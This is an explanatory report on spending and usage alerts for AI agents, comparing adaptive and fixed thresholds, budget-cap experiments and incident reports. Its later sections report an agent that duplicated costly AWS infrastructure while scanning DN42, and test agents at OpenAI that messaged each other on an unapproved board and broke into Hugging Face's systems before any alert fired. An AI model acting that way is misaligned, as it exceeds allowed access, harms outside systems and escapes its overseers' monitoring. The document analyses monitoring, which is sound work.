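Products differ in how they treat a new agent with no past use. Microsoft's dynamic thresholds don't trigger alerts until they have at least three days and 30 readings of data, according to *Troubleshoot Azure Monitor metric alerts*. At $180 an hour, a retry loop that starts on the agent's first day could cost $12,960 in those three days. CloudWatch shows an approximate band first. AWS's *Create Anomaly Detection Alarm* says the actual band can take three hours to appear and the model can take up to two weeks to train.

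Two weeks may not be enough to train an adaptive threshold on a daily total, which produces only 14 readings. In *cloudwatch alarm with sum over 1 day never stops training*, a question on AWS's user forum, a customer reports that the band became extremely narrow after 14 days and the alarm started going off several times a day. The customer previewed a higher threshold setting, but it didn't widen the band enough. An operator could start a new agent with a similar agent's baseline and use fixed limits as a backup.

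Past faults distort the baseline of an established agent. According to Microsoft's *Generally available* (2022), a long service problem could affect Azure's thresholds long after it ended, so Microsoft began to detect prolonged outages automatically and remove them from the training data. CloudWatch lets operators exclude periods by hand, and AWS's *Create a CloudWatch alarm based on anomaly detection* calls it "critical" to exclude outages, deployments and holidays. Manual exclusion only works for faults that somebody has noticed. A fault already present when the operator collected the first baseline will count as normal use.

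### Changes of model, prompt or price

A rolling baseline adjusts to a release's higher cost within days, whether or not anyone approved the increase. When the browser tools raise the support agent's cost from $200 to $332 a day, the first day's cost is 1.66 times the previous seven-day mean and the second day's is 1.52 times. On the third day the ratio falls to 1.40 and an alert set at 1.5 times clears, even though the agent is still on course to exceed its monthly budget.

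Price cuts are easier to overlook because they don't trigger an alert. If the provider halves its prices, the support agent's normal cost falls to $100 a day, but a limit of 1.5 times the old average is still $300. Usage could almost triple that day without an alert. An operator who stores token counts can recalculate past costs at the new prices and keep the whole baseline.

A new model or prompt is harder to allow for, because it can change the number of calls and tokens as well as the price, so the operator needs new data. AWS recommends comparing anomalies with deployments and configuration or model changes, which speeds up the search for a cause. But an unrelated fault can start on the same day as a release, so the operator still has to read some sessions to tell their effects apart.

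After a release, the operator can reset the baseline to use only new readings. Azure, for example, has a setting to ignore data before a chosen date. But a team that releases every week and discards earlier data each time will never have the three weeks of data needed to learn a weekly pattern. It would do better to keep the pattern and adjust its level. If the new version costs 20% more per session and someone has agreed that the increase is acceptable, the team can multiply every hour's baseline by 1.2.

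A CUSUM or EWMA chart also needs a reset after an alert, because old readings can keep the plotted value above the limit. In a Montana State University example with 25 samples of piston rings, an EWMA chart signals seven times without resets, but only four times when the average restarts at the target after each signal.

After a repair, the support agent's chart could restart at $50, half its limit, so that it alerts sooner if the repair hasn't worked. The textbook chapter calls this a head start. It cuts the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation rise from 10.4 readings to 6.4, but only slightly shortens the average time between false alarms, from 465 readings to 430.

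### A fixed ceiling over an adaptive warning

Adaptive limits are better at finding unusual use, and fixed limits are better at containing losses. An operator can combine them by using the adaptive limit for warnings and placing fixed limits above it that don't change when the baseline does. For the support agent, the combination might be:

| Rule | Response | Follows past use? |
|---|---|---|
| A day costs 1.5 times the median for that weekday over four weeks, and at least $50 more | Warning | Yes |
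| $1,750 in seven days | Warning | No |
| $150 in an hour | Critical alert | No |
| $600 in a day | Stop the agent | No |

The weekday rule allows a normal $290 Monday, since Monday's limit is $435. It also flags the browser tools every day for two weeks, while the seven-day mean flags them for two days, because a new cost takes longer to affect a four-week median. The $50 minimum matters mainly for small agents, whose costs can double from one dollar to two.

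The seven-day total, taken from the burn-rate rules, catches slow growth, and the weekly peak doesn't affect it. If cost grows by 5% a day, the total passes $1,750 on day 8, three days after the CUSUM chart raises an alert. The delay adds about $245 in excess spending, which many operators can reasonably accept for a rule they can set up in an ordinary budget tool. Operators with hundreds of agents or tighter margins have more reason to run CUSUM.

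Only the fixed hourly rule sends a critical alert, because its limit is based on the loss the company can tolerate. Even if a bad week raises the adaptive limit, the retry loop still triggers a critical alert after about 47 minutes. The fixed rules also cover a new agent from its first day, before the weekday rule has any data.

Fixed ceilings become outdated when the business grows. If the number of customers rises by half, the support agent will cost $2,100 a week and the seven-day warning will stay on. Someone then has to approve a larger budget and raise the ceiling, or find a way to reduce the cost. Software shouldn't raise the ceiling automatically, because the ceiling would then follow the growth it was supposed to limit.

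## Experiments that compare limits and detectors on agents

Zhang and colleagues, Khan, and Chen and colleagues have each tested usage limits on agents. In all three tests, software stops the agent or refuses its next call, and nobody receives an alert. The results help an operator choose what to measure and where to set a hard cap, but they don't show whether a person would respond to an alert in time. Most of this work is in preprints, and many of the samples are small.

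### Prompt growth against a fixed ceiling

Zhang and colleagues studied tools that inflate an agent's costs by adding unnecessary work, often by returning far more text than the task needs. Before each call, their software checks the prompt's size, its growth since the last call, the number of tool calls, and total spending. If any of these exceeds its limit, the software doesn't send the call.

At its middle setting, the growth rule fires when one step adds more than 10,000 tokens to the prompt, or when it adds more than 2,000 tokens and more than three times the length of the session's first prompt. The support agent normally adds 1,000 tokens per step. Its first prompt has 2,000 tokens, so the rule would fire if one step added more than 6,000.

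Zhang and colleagues ran 210 harmless scenarios once on each of four models, and once more on one of those models through a second provider. The rule fired in two of the 1,050 runs, a false-positive rate of 0.19%. Both runs had a short first prompt, so ordinary growth was large in proportion to it. A variant that treats first prompts shorter than 768 tokens as 768 tokens long never fired, nor did a plain ceiling of 20,000 tokens per prompt.

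The difference between the variant and the ceiling appeared when Zhang and colleagues replayed recordings of six cost-inflating tools. Both rules stopped all six, but the ceiling let through about five times as much of the cost:

| Rule | False positives | Average turn when it fired | Share of cost already spent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Growth rule | 2 of 1,050 | – | 4.1% |
| Growth rule with 768-token minimum | 0 of 1,050 | 2.33 | 5.1% |
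| 20,000-token ceiling | 0 of 1,050 | 4.67 | 26.1% |

Zhang and colleagues chose the 768-token minimum after seeing the two false positives. A minimum of 512 tokens removed neither, because three times 512 is 1,536, below the 2,000 tokens the rule already required. A minimum of 768 raises the limit to 2,304 tokens, so both false positives must have come from steps that added between 2,000 and 2,304 tokens. A slightly longer tool result would have set off the 768-token variant too.

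A detector with zero false positives in 1,050 runs could still have a true false-positive rate of about 0.29%, using the rule that an event never seen in n independent runs could have a rate of about 3/n. The five sets of runs repeated the same scenarios, so they aren't fully independent. Counting only one set of 210 runs raises the figure to 1.4%. At these rates, the support agent's 1,000 sessions a day could include 3 to 14 false stops. If one session in 10,000 is faulty, even the measured rate of 0.19% would produce about 19 false stops for every real fault.

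The harmless runs were also short, averaging about three turns. The support agent's prompt passes 20,000 tokens on its 20th call, so the ceiling would cut off every longer session, including those of customers with complicated problems. On the general-purpose platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median call had about 70,000 input tokens, so the same ceiling would block most of the work. The growth rule works better for long sessions because slow accumulation of text does not trigger it.

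However, the growth rule would miss the support agent's retry loop, because the loop's prompt never grows. The 20,000-token ceiling would catch the loop, but only because this session's history happens to be 21,500 tokens long. A cap on spending or on identical requests would catch it whatever the length of the history.

The growth rule compares a session with its own first prompt. It uses no data from earlier sessions, so it works on an agent's first day. But it isn't a learned baseline either, so the experiment doesn't show whether adaptive thresholds beat fixed ones. It suggests that a limit on change can catch a sudden fault sooner than a limit on size.

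### What the growth rule adds to a spending cap

Most operators would use a growth rule alongside other limits, so its value depends on what those limits would have caught without it. Zhang and colleagues replayed one recording of each cost-inflating tool with all four rules, then removed one rule at a time. Removing the growth rule left one of the six sessions unchanged. The other five ran until turns 4 to 6 and cost 8 to 13 cents more before another rule stopped them.

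The growth rule saves only ten cents in one session, but a faulty tool can affect every session that uses it. If all 1,000 of the support agent's daily sessions used the tool, the rule would save roughly $100 a day. An operator could also notice the faulty tool after the rule stops the first few sessions, and remove it.

With all four rules on, the software stopped every one of 41 recorded sessions at strict, middle and relaxed settings. The growth rule or the size ceiling triggered first in nearly all of them, so these recordings barely tested the limits on tool calls and spending. Recordings also can't show how an agent would have behaved if the limits had applied from the start.

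Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran live tests. Their software stopped 23 of 25 sessions with a cost-inflating tool, and a provider's limit on request size stopped the other two. In a separate test on one model, the software stopped all ten such sessions and let all 20 harmless four-step tasks finish. Someone who knows a limit can probe it and stay just below it, so a growth rule still needs a hard spending cap as a backup.

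An operator can also shorten tool results instead of stopping the agent. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping the full text of earlier tool results, replacing it with short summaries of facts, and deleting it. On tasks that needed the earlier results, agents with summaries succeeded 10 out of 12 times with one model and 11 out of 12 with another. When the results were deleted, they succeeded 2 out of 12 times with each model. In a companion set of tasks, keeping the full text cost 21% to 30% more than keeping summaries. When a legitimate tool returns too much, shortening the results is better than ending a customer's session.

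### Caps that stop legitimate work

Limits that look safe on short tasks can interrupt legitimate work on long ones. Zhang and colleagues' middle setting allowed an agent five tool turns in a row. When they ran 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps, the limit interrupted all 60 at turn 6. This outcome was certain in advance because even the shortest workflow had eight consecutive steps. The same limit would also interrupt the support agent's ordinary ten-call session if nearly every call used a tool.

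Zhang and colleagues replaced this turn limit with one that accounts for prompt growth. The new limit interrupted none of the 60 workflows, though the $0.10 spending cap still stopped seven. They developed the new limit on these same workflows, so the result is weaker evidence than a test on new ones would be. The new limit might also fail to stop a retry loop that adds no text to the prompt.

The $0.10 cap shows the same problem with dollar limits. In the tests for which Zhang and colleagues had prices, 51 of 69 sessions with a cost-inflating tool cost more than $0.10, while the most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost $0.025. The cap would have stopped none of those ordinary sessions, but with only nine of them, the true rate of false stops could be as high as 28%. When the researchers applied the cap to 24 longer workflows, it stopped nine (38%) before they finished.

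Cost can also fail to separate faulty sessions from normal ones. In a comparison of matched four-turn tasks, sessions with a cost-inflating tool cost on average between 12% less and 31% more than ordinary sessions, so a dollar limit could hardly have distinguished the two this early in a session.

### Releasing the budget as work progresses

For the 24 longer workflows, Zhang and colleagues compared the fixed $0.10 cap with a budget that grows as the agent completes its task. Each workflow had ten milestones. The growing budget started at $0.10 and rose to $0.13 after seven milestones and to $0.16 after all ten. A separate program checked each milestone, so the agent couldn't raise its budget just by claiming progress. Both versions used Mistral Small 4, with the other three rules turned off.

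| | Fixed $0.10 cap | Budget released on progress |
|---|---:|---:|
| Successful workflows | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Stopped before completion | 9 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Mean cost per workflow | $0.099 | $0.113 |
| Total cost per success | $0.183 | $0.123 |

The last row divides the cost of all 24 workflows by the number that succeeded. The fixed cap cost less per workflow but about 50% more per success, because the operator still paid for the work done before the cap stopped a workflow.

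The comparison doesn't show that progress checks beat a higher fixed cap. A flat cap of $0.16 is never lower than the budget released in stages, so the same 22 workflows would have finished under it. Progress checks save money by stopping a stuck session at $0.10 instead of $0.16, but the experiment didn't measure that saving because the workflows contained no deliberate faults.

The order of the runs also affected results under the fixed cap. With that cap, 4 of 12 runs succeeded when the capped run of a workflow came first, and 9 of 12 succeeded when it came second. The second run could reuse text that the provider had cached during the first, which probably brought the cost of the same work under $0.10. Under the staged budget, 11 of 12 runs succeeded in either position. A dollar cap set while caching works well may therefore stop healthy sessions when caching fails.

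Zhang and colleagues also tried the staged budget on 12 other workflows with a second model. Nine finished, and the budget interrupted none of the 12. They then applied a fixed $0.10 cap to recordings of those runs and found that only seven would have finished. This result also favors the staged budget, but a difference of two workflows is small.

Tying an agent's budget to verified progress is most practical where the operator already has records to check. For the support agent, the company could release more money once its order database shows that the agent has found the right order or issued an approved refund. Someone has to define these checks for each type of request. A conversation in which the agent only gives advice may have no such milestone, so a higher fixed cap is simpler there.

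### Step counters, late checks and reservations

In a test published in June 2026, Khan compared limits that developers already use. The agents had a budget of $0.0054 for a task that makes them retry after errors. The comparison included the step limits in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which are toolkits for building agents. Two other methods add up spending after each call, one inside the agent's program and one in a proxy that passes calls to the provider. Khan's own program estimates the maximum cost of a call and reserves that amount before sending the call.

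Khan ran most combinations ten times. The table gives average spending as a share of the budget, so anything above 100% is an overshoot:

| Limit | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LangGraph, 20 steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | No run finished |
| AutoGen, 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Cost check after each call, in the program | 116% | 168% | 113% |
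| Cost check after each call, in a proxy | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Cost reserved before each call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

Step limits were the least reliable way to control spending. With the same five-iteration limit, CrewAI stayed within the budget on GPT-4o mini but spent almost 14 times the budget on Claude Haiku 4.5. Khan included step limits because developers use them as dollar caps, though the toolkits' designers didn't intend them that way.

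A step limit also has no effect if the agent fails before reaching it. CrewAI's runs on Llama 3.3 failed because the model kept writing badly formed tool requests. CrewAI's automatic retries ran out before the step limit could apply, so the limit would not have given an operator any control over the cost of those retries.

The checks made after each call let one call exceed the budget, then blocked the next. Spending overshot the budget by up to 68% because the budget covered only one or two calls. With the support agent's $1 session cap and retries at $0.05 each, the overshoot would be at most 5%. Checking after each call is good enough when the cap is many times the price of a call and only one call runs at a time.

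Reserving money first kept every run within budget, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0% because the program refused the first call, so the agent did no work. A second test, with Claude Sonnet 4 and a larger budget of $0.02, is more informative. The five other methods overshot in all 30 of their runs, and reservation overshot in none. Khan cautions that the 30 runs are closer to one observation, because he had turned off the model's randomness and they were nearly identical.

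Khan then ran 160 sessions on two models at several levels of randomness. No session exceeded its budget, and the program never wrongly refused a call. With a sample of this size, the true rate of either error could still be almost 2%. A four-line Python counter using the same cost estimates also produced no overshoots in 30 runs, so an operator with a single agent doesn't need Khan's specialised program to prevent them.

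The exact percentages depend heavily on the task. In separate runs without a spending cap, the agents stopped on their own after using 9% of the budget on GPT-4o mini and 66% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Khan tested only tasks built around retries, and the models are now old. But each method still checks and spends in the same order, so the ranking of the methods is more useful than the size of each overshoot.

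### The price of reserving in advance

Khan's program reserves enough money to cover a cautious count of the input and the longest output allowed, and returns what is unused after the call. Across 5,190 calls, the average reservation was 6.2 times the actual cost, but the median was 2.5 times. A version that adjusts its estimates using actual costs from earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1 times.

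Reserving more than a call costs makes a cap stop sessions early. Without reservations, the support agent's $1 cap allows 27 calls in an uncached session. If the program reserves six times the cost of each call, it refuses the 23rd call, when the session has spent only $0.70. The operator would have to raise the cap to about $1.33 to allow 27 calls again.

Khan saw the same effect when he added reservations to Rig, another agent toolkit. He gave the agent 40 tasks and a budget of $0.05. The program completed 22 tasks and refused 18, leaving $0.0096 unspent, which was enough for about five more tasks at the average cost of the completed ones.

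Lowering the safety margin wastes less money but makes an overshoot more likely. Khan tried margins from 1 to 3 times the estimated cost on one task and saw no overshoots in 75 runs. At the lowest margin, calls used 60% of the money reserved for them, compared with 30% at the highest. But for prompts with complicated tool descriptions, the actual cost was sometimes almost twice his unadjusted estimate. An agent with many tools therefore needs a larger margin than one that mostly exchanges short messages.

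Reservations can still be too small for models that generate hidden reasoning text, which the provider bills as output. According to Khan, this text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. That could raise the cost of a normal support agent call from $0.02 to between $0.055 and $0.37, so one call could use more than a third of the session cap.

Khan recommends that operators first set the provider's limit on reasoning tokens and then add that number of tokens to each reservation. With a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens, the support agent would reserve about one cent more per call. Without a limit, the operator should treat the session cap as approximate and keep a provider's spending cap as a backup.

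The method also relies on the provider to report usage correctly. When Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget, and the average overshoot across all sessions was 14%. With only a fifth of the cost reported, every session went over, by 138% on average. Comparing the reported costs with the real bill every three calls cut the average overshoot to 23%. That correction needs billing data within seconds, but AWS's can arrive a day late, so most operators could only use it to adjust the next day's estimates.

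### Budgets learned from earlier runs

Chen and colleagues used past runs to set the token budgets in their customer-service tests, so their method is closer to a learned baseline than the growth rule is. For each training task, they found the largest token budget any step needed, then took a high percentile of those amounts. They checked this figure against tasks left out of the calculation and raised it to cover those that needed many tokens. They set a separate budget for each model and type of work.

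The amount of data needed depends on how often the operator will accept stopping healthy work. Suppose the operator wants no more than a share *a* of healthy tasks to exceed the budget. The method then needs at least

(1 − a)/a

training tasks. That is 19 tasks for 5%, 99 for 1% and 9,999 for 0.01%. The support agent handles 9,999 sessions in ten days, but the calculation treats each failed training task as infinitely expensive, so the operator would need more if any failed. Chen and colleagues also warn that the method doesn't guarantee the chosen rate on new tasks.

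The experiment compared an agent that had learned budgets with one that had no budgets. It didn't test a fixed limit of the same average size, so it is unclear from the results whether learning the budget was worthwhile. Token use still differed enough between types of work to be a reason to set a separate budget for each. Without budgets, one model used an average of 93,000 tokens on a retail task and 277,000 on a telecom task. A single limit high enough for telecom would let a faulty retail session use several times its normal amount.

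Chen and colleagues report task success instead of a false-positive rate. On healthy tasks, the same model's success rate fell from 69% to 64% in retail and rose from 90% to 100% for airlines. Every airline result is a multiple of 5%, so a five-point change there may reflect a single task. These figures don't rule out a small number of harmful stops.

The budgets reduced token use less and caused more tasks to fail when tools kept adding unnecessary text. At the highest level of added text tested, the budgets cut token use by 22.5% but lowered the success rate from 57% to 43%.

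Chen and colleagues froze the budgets after training, so these are fixed limits calculated from past data. Slow growth can raise a rolling baseline but not these limits. The operator has to recalculate them after changing the model or its tools.

### Late alarms and lucky alarms

A test can make a poor detector look good if it counts only whether an alarm went off. By that measure, the 20,000-token ceiling and the adjusted growth rule tie, since both stopped all six cost-inflating tools. They differ in how much had already been spent when they stopped each tool. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, raise a similar objection to tests of software that watches agents for misuse. Using about 6,200 recorded conversations, they credit an alarm only if it comes between the agent's first harmful step and the point when the harm is complete. They allow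 false positives in up to 10% of harmless conversations. For the support agent, that would mean up to 100 false alarms a day.

Long faults can also make a random alarm look accurate. Suppose an alarm goes off at random in 1% of minutes, and a test counts a fault as detected if the alarm goes off at any point during it. The retry loop takes 500 minutes to use up the month's spare budget, so the random alarm has a 99% chance of going off in that time. It also raises about 14 false alarms on every healthy day. A complex detector should have to beat both this random alarm and a fixed limit before an operator pays for it.

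The most useful scores for usage alerts are the money spent before the alarm and the number of false alarms a day, and an operator can measure both without a public benchmark. To count false alarms, the operator can replay a month of stored sessions through each proposed limit and see how many healthy sessions it would have flagged, provided someone reads a sample to check that they were healthy. To measure the spending, the operator can insert an artificial retry loop at several times of day and add up what it spends before each limit acts. The second test misses kinds of fault that nobody thought to insert.

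### Applying these results to alerts

A limit that triggers two turns sooner matters much less when a person has to respond. If the support agent makes its ten calls within a minute, the gap between turns 2.33 and 4.67 is about 14 seconds. Software can prevent another expensive call in that time, but someone who takes 30 minutes to respond gains almost nothing from it. An operator choosing an alert rule should therefore care more about false alarms than about a few turns of delay.

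The harm from a false positive also depends on how the system responds. If the growth rule's 0.19% false-positive rate held for the support agent, about two healthy sessions a day would trigger it. An automatic stop would leave those two customers without an answer. A critical alert could wake someone twice unnecessarily, while an informational entry could wait for the next review.

A threshold that is too strict as a hard cap can still be useful as an alert. The $0.10 cap ended nine legitimate workflows, but an informational alert at $0.10 would have let them continue and left a record of which ones were expensive. The operator could have used that record to choose a higher hard cap.

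## What incident reports show about missed and late alerts

In most public reports of runaway agents, people learned of the problem from a bill, a dashboard or somebody else's announcement. These reports can show where an alert was missing or late, but they only cover cases that went badly enough for someone to write about them.

### Khan's catalogue of budget overruns

Khan based his tests of spending limits on a catalogue of incident reports. It contains 63 confirmed incidents from 21 agent frameworks (toolkits for building agents) between 2023 and April 2026. Another 47 entries mostly concern missing or broken budget controls, and include users' requests for limits that their framework didn't offer.

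Khan started with GitHub projects that had at least 1,000 stars and kept those that offered a budget setting or had a bug report about runaway spending. He then searched their public bug reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Of the 167 candidates, he kept the 110 that included a loss or a jump in token use, a specific cause, or an acknowledgement from the project's maintainers.

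A second rater, who hadn't seen the first set of labels, sorted the entries into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements and feature requests. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). However, the figure of 63 comes from a separate grouping that the second rater didn't score. Under the labels that both raters used, 82 entries are bugs. Khan acknowledges that bugs are hard to distinguish from feature requests, so 63 is best treated as approximate.

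He also sorted all 110 entries by cause:

| Main cause | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Poor cost visibility | 22 | 9 |
| Growing prompts | 13 | 7 |
| Costs multiplied through storage | 13 | 5 |
| No budget control | 12 | 6 |
| One agent delegating to several others | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

The raters agreed much less about causes, with a kappa of 0.44. In many agents, a retry loop also makes the prompt grow, so one report can reasonably fit two rows. Agreement was better for poor cost visibility (0.78) and for media (0.65). The count of 22 entries for cost visibility is therefore more reliable than the count of 27 for retry loops.

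Poor cost visibility can make spending alerts unreliable. Khan cites four bug reports from one framework, Pydantic AI, in which the provider's usage data was incomplete. He also warns that if a program cancels a response partway through, the provider may never send the final token count. In both cases, the operator's total would be too low, and a spending alert might not go off.

Some frameworks had limits that didn't work as users expected. In Mastra, the token limiter didn't run on each pass of the agent's loop, so it couldn't stop a loop in progress. Pydantic AI had the opposite problem. An example in its own documentation failed because it hit the default token limit.

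One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150, which dominates the catalogue's dollar total. Another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code because it kept repeating its compaction step. At that rate, about $59 a day, an alert at $100 a day would never have fired, but an alert at $100 in a rolling week would have fired on the second day. A related report links to at least ten others from August to December 2025 that describe the same fault.

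The largest single call in the catalogue came from Mastra, where a model observing the agent used up to 2 million tokens in one call when the agent used tools heavily. At Sonnet 5.5's input price, that would cost $4, as much as 20 normal sessions of the support agent. The support agent's limit of $0.25 per call would block such a call only if the operator also applied it to the observer. An operator who uses a model to read sessions or sort alerts should therefore include its calls in the budget.

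Developers often fixed these bugs quickly once someone reported them. Several of the fixes Khan describes took two days or less, although one bug stayed open for more than 13 months. He found no case in which someone stopped an overrun before a user paid for it. His method was unlikely to find one, because people rarely file bug reports about loops that an alert stopped in time.

### Why the catalogue can't give a failure rate

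Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of sessions, including those without incidents, and nobody has that number for these frameworks. The rate would be about 1 in 16,000 if the 63 incidents came from a million sessions, and about 1 in 16 million if they came from a billion.

The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on this rate. If a detector catches 99% of faulty sessions and flags 0.1% of healthy ones, about 6% of its alerts would be real at the first rate and about 0.006% at the second.

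Khan also chose projects partly because their users had complained about costs. To check how much this mattered, he selected 20 projects by popularity alone and read 186 of their 3,461 bug reports. He found qualifying reports in 12 of the 20 projects (60%), so the problem isn't confined to the projects he picked first. But only one person rated this second group, and the 60% doesn't account for project size. A framework with one complaint counts the same whether it has ten users or a million. The sample also leaves out companies that build agents privately.

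The number of entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 25 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. Khan doesn't treat this as evidence that overruns are becoming more common, because the number of frameworks and users grew over the same period.

*This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a survey by the software vendor WitnessAI in which 68% of US companies reported that at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year. This is weak evidence of how often agents malfunction, because a project can also exceed its budget when customers like it. Operators who need a fault rate will have to estimate it from their own sessions.

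### Amazon's author-matching job

Amazon used Claude to match author records with product listings in its store. The project cost $1.8 million, 860% over budget, and failed, according to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*. Nobody noticed the overrun for five months. The Financial Times first reported the case from an internal Amazon meeting.

The warning sign was the Amazon project's own spending. If $1.8 million was the total, the budget was about $187,500. The Next Web blames the delay partly on monthly invoices, but about five invoices would have arrived in five months. It seems more likely that nobody compared the spending with the budget. Jacobs, in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*, quotes a senior employee who found it "difficult to figure out how much anything [AI related] costs". Neither account identifies the person who eventually noticed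 the overspending.

An ordinary budget alert would probably have been enough to catch the overspending. If the project spent evenly over five months, it used half its budget in 8 days and all of it in 16. This is an inference, and the alert would have come later if spending started slowly. An adaptive threshold might never have fired, because the overspending would have been part of its first baseline.

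A second Amazon project, meant to speed up deliveries, cost an extra $134,000, and Jacobs reports that the overrun took more than two weeks to catch. That is at most about $9,600 a day, close to the author-matching job's roughly $10,750 a day above budget. The two losses therefore differed mostly because one project ran longer before someone noticed, which is consistent with the loss formula.

Amazon objected that these were isolated examples and didn't represent how its teams use AI, which is a fair reason not to use them to estimate how common overruns are. But its engineers are building automatic limits and better real-time tracking of spending.

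### A network scan that cost $6,531

In May 2026, an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise running internet infrastructure. According to Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), the agent first contacted the network on 9 May, when it asked the administrators to register it.

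The agent chose a setup with five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, and other equipment. InfoQ reports that the agent then ran its set-up template repeatedly and created duplicates of the whole system. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the DN42 community estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

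Those members had suspected trouble from the first day, and one of them raised concerns about the agent's plan to index the network less than two hours after they began discussing its request. But they were worried about the scan, and they could not see the bill.

The earliest useful signal was the launch of the first large server. AWS's activity log records such launches as quickly as it records model calls, and Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends setting alerts on them. An alert on any server above a modest size could plausibly have reached the operator before the agent made its first duplicate, though this is an inference. A token limit would probably have missed the problem, because most of the cost came from rented equipment.

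### A $14,000 bill from stolen keys

A three-person agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude models on Bedrock, and AWS charged the agency $14,000 for a single day. According to InfoQ, the agency had used the keys to experiment with a chatbot. The chatbot was meant to run on Haiku, a cheaper Claude model, and cost less than $100, but the keys gave access to every model on Bedrock.

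As in the DN42 case, the first warning came from the credit card. The chatbot hadn't malfunctioned. If the agency had counted calls inside the chatbot's program, it would have seen nothing unusual, because the attackers made their calls without using that program. Only a count across the whole account would have included those calls.

An alert on the total number of model calls in AWS's activity log could have fired within minutes, because the day's charge was roughly a thousand times the usual monthly bill. If the attackers used models other than Haiku, an alert on the first call to one of them would have fired even sooner. Both thresholds are inferences from the reported facts. AWS's anomaly detector might not have flagged the spending even a day later, since it didn't cover Claude on Bedrock for part of 2026.

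### How much a spending threshold could have saved

The table gives an estimate of when a spending alert would have fired in each case, assuming that spending was spread evenly over 150 days for Amazon and over 24 hours for the other two.

| Case | Average spending | Threshold | Alert with live data | Alert with a 24-hour lag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Author matching | $12,000 a day | $187,500 in total | Day 16 | Day 17 |
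| Network scan | $272 an hour | $100 in a day | After 22 minutes | After 24 hours 22 minutes |
| Stolen keys | $583 an hour | $100 in a day | After 10 minutes | After 24 hours 10 minutes |

Slow billing data would have added only about $12,000 to Amazon's $1.8 million loss. The company had plenty of time to react and needed someone to receive a message when the project passed its budget.

In the other two cases, the alert would have arrived after a full day of spending. Lowering the threshold from $100 to $10 would have triggered it less than 20 minutes earlier. These operators needed faster data or a hard cap that didn't depend on billing data.

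Live data doesn't help if nobody is looking at it. In a smaller case, Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, was at dinner when he checked his usage dashboard and found that a weekend of coding had cost $1,000. Lichtenberg reports that his account automatically bought another $1,000 of credit whenever it ran out. Many of his staff had spending limits, but he didn't. A message at each purchase would have warned him without any statistical analysis, and the first message would have come sooner if the account had bought $100 of credit at a time.

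### The Hugging Face intrusion

An agent's spending is a poor indicator of harm when the harm is mainly to someone else's systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, present an outside account based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, gives the dates of the intrusion and of OpenAI's public disclosure. Together, the accounts give this timeline:

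| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7–13 | About 1,200 agents exchange messages on a board that OpenAI hadn't approved |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to check whether its own data are affected |
| 19 | OpenAI's monitoring tool flags unusual activity on OpenAI's systems |
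| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and contacts Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its agents' role |

The alert came 12 days after the period began and six days after the intrusion ended. By then, Hugging Face's announcement had been public for three days, and OpenAI had asked about the incident without knowing that its own agents might be responsible.

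The alert was also partly luck. According to OpenAI, it came from activity on the company's own infrastructure that played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the alert would not have fired. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. The outside investigators' counts don't show how much usage had changed by then, because they covered only the period OpenAI set, 7 to 13 July (Greenblatt, 2026).

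The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files during the week-long investigation period, Willison reports, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The traffic averaged only 58 messages and files per agent, or about eight a day, so a limit on each agent's request rate would have had to be extremely low to catch it.

A count of messages between agents would have been much more informative. OpenAI meant these agents to work in isolation, so the expected number was zero, and even one message deserved attention. An alert set to trigger at the first message needs no baseline or estimate of normal variation, but it does require someone to decide in advance which events should never happen, and software that can detect them. It is uncertain whether OpenAI's monitoring could have counted these messages at the time.

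Hugging Face faced a similar problem as the target of an attack by agents. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives a total of 17,600 actions by the attacking agents. If they all took place from 11 to 13 July, they averaged about four a minute, fewer than the support agent's normal seven calls a minute. On a platform with many users, that activity would be unlikely to trigger a limit on total requests.

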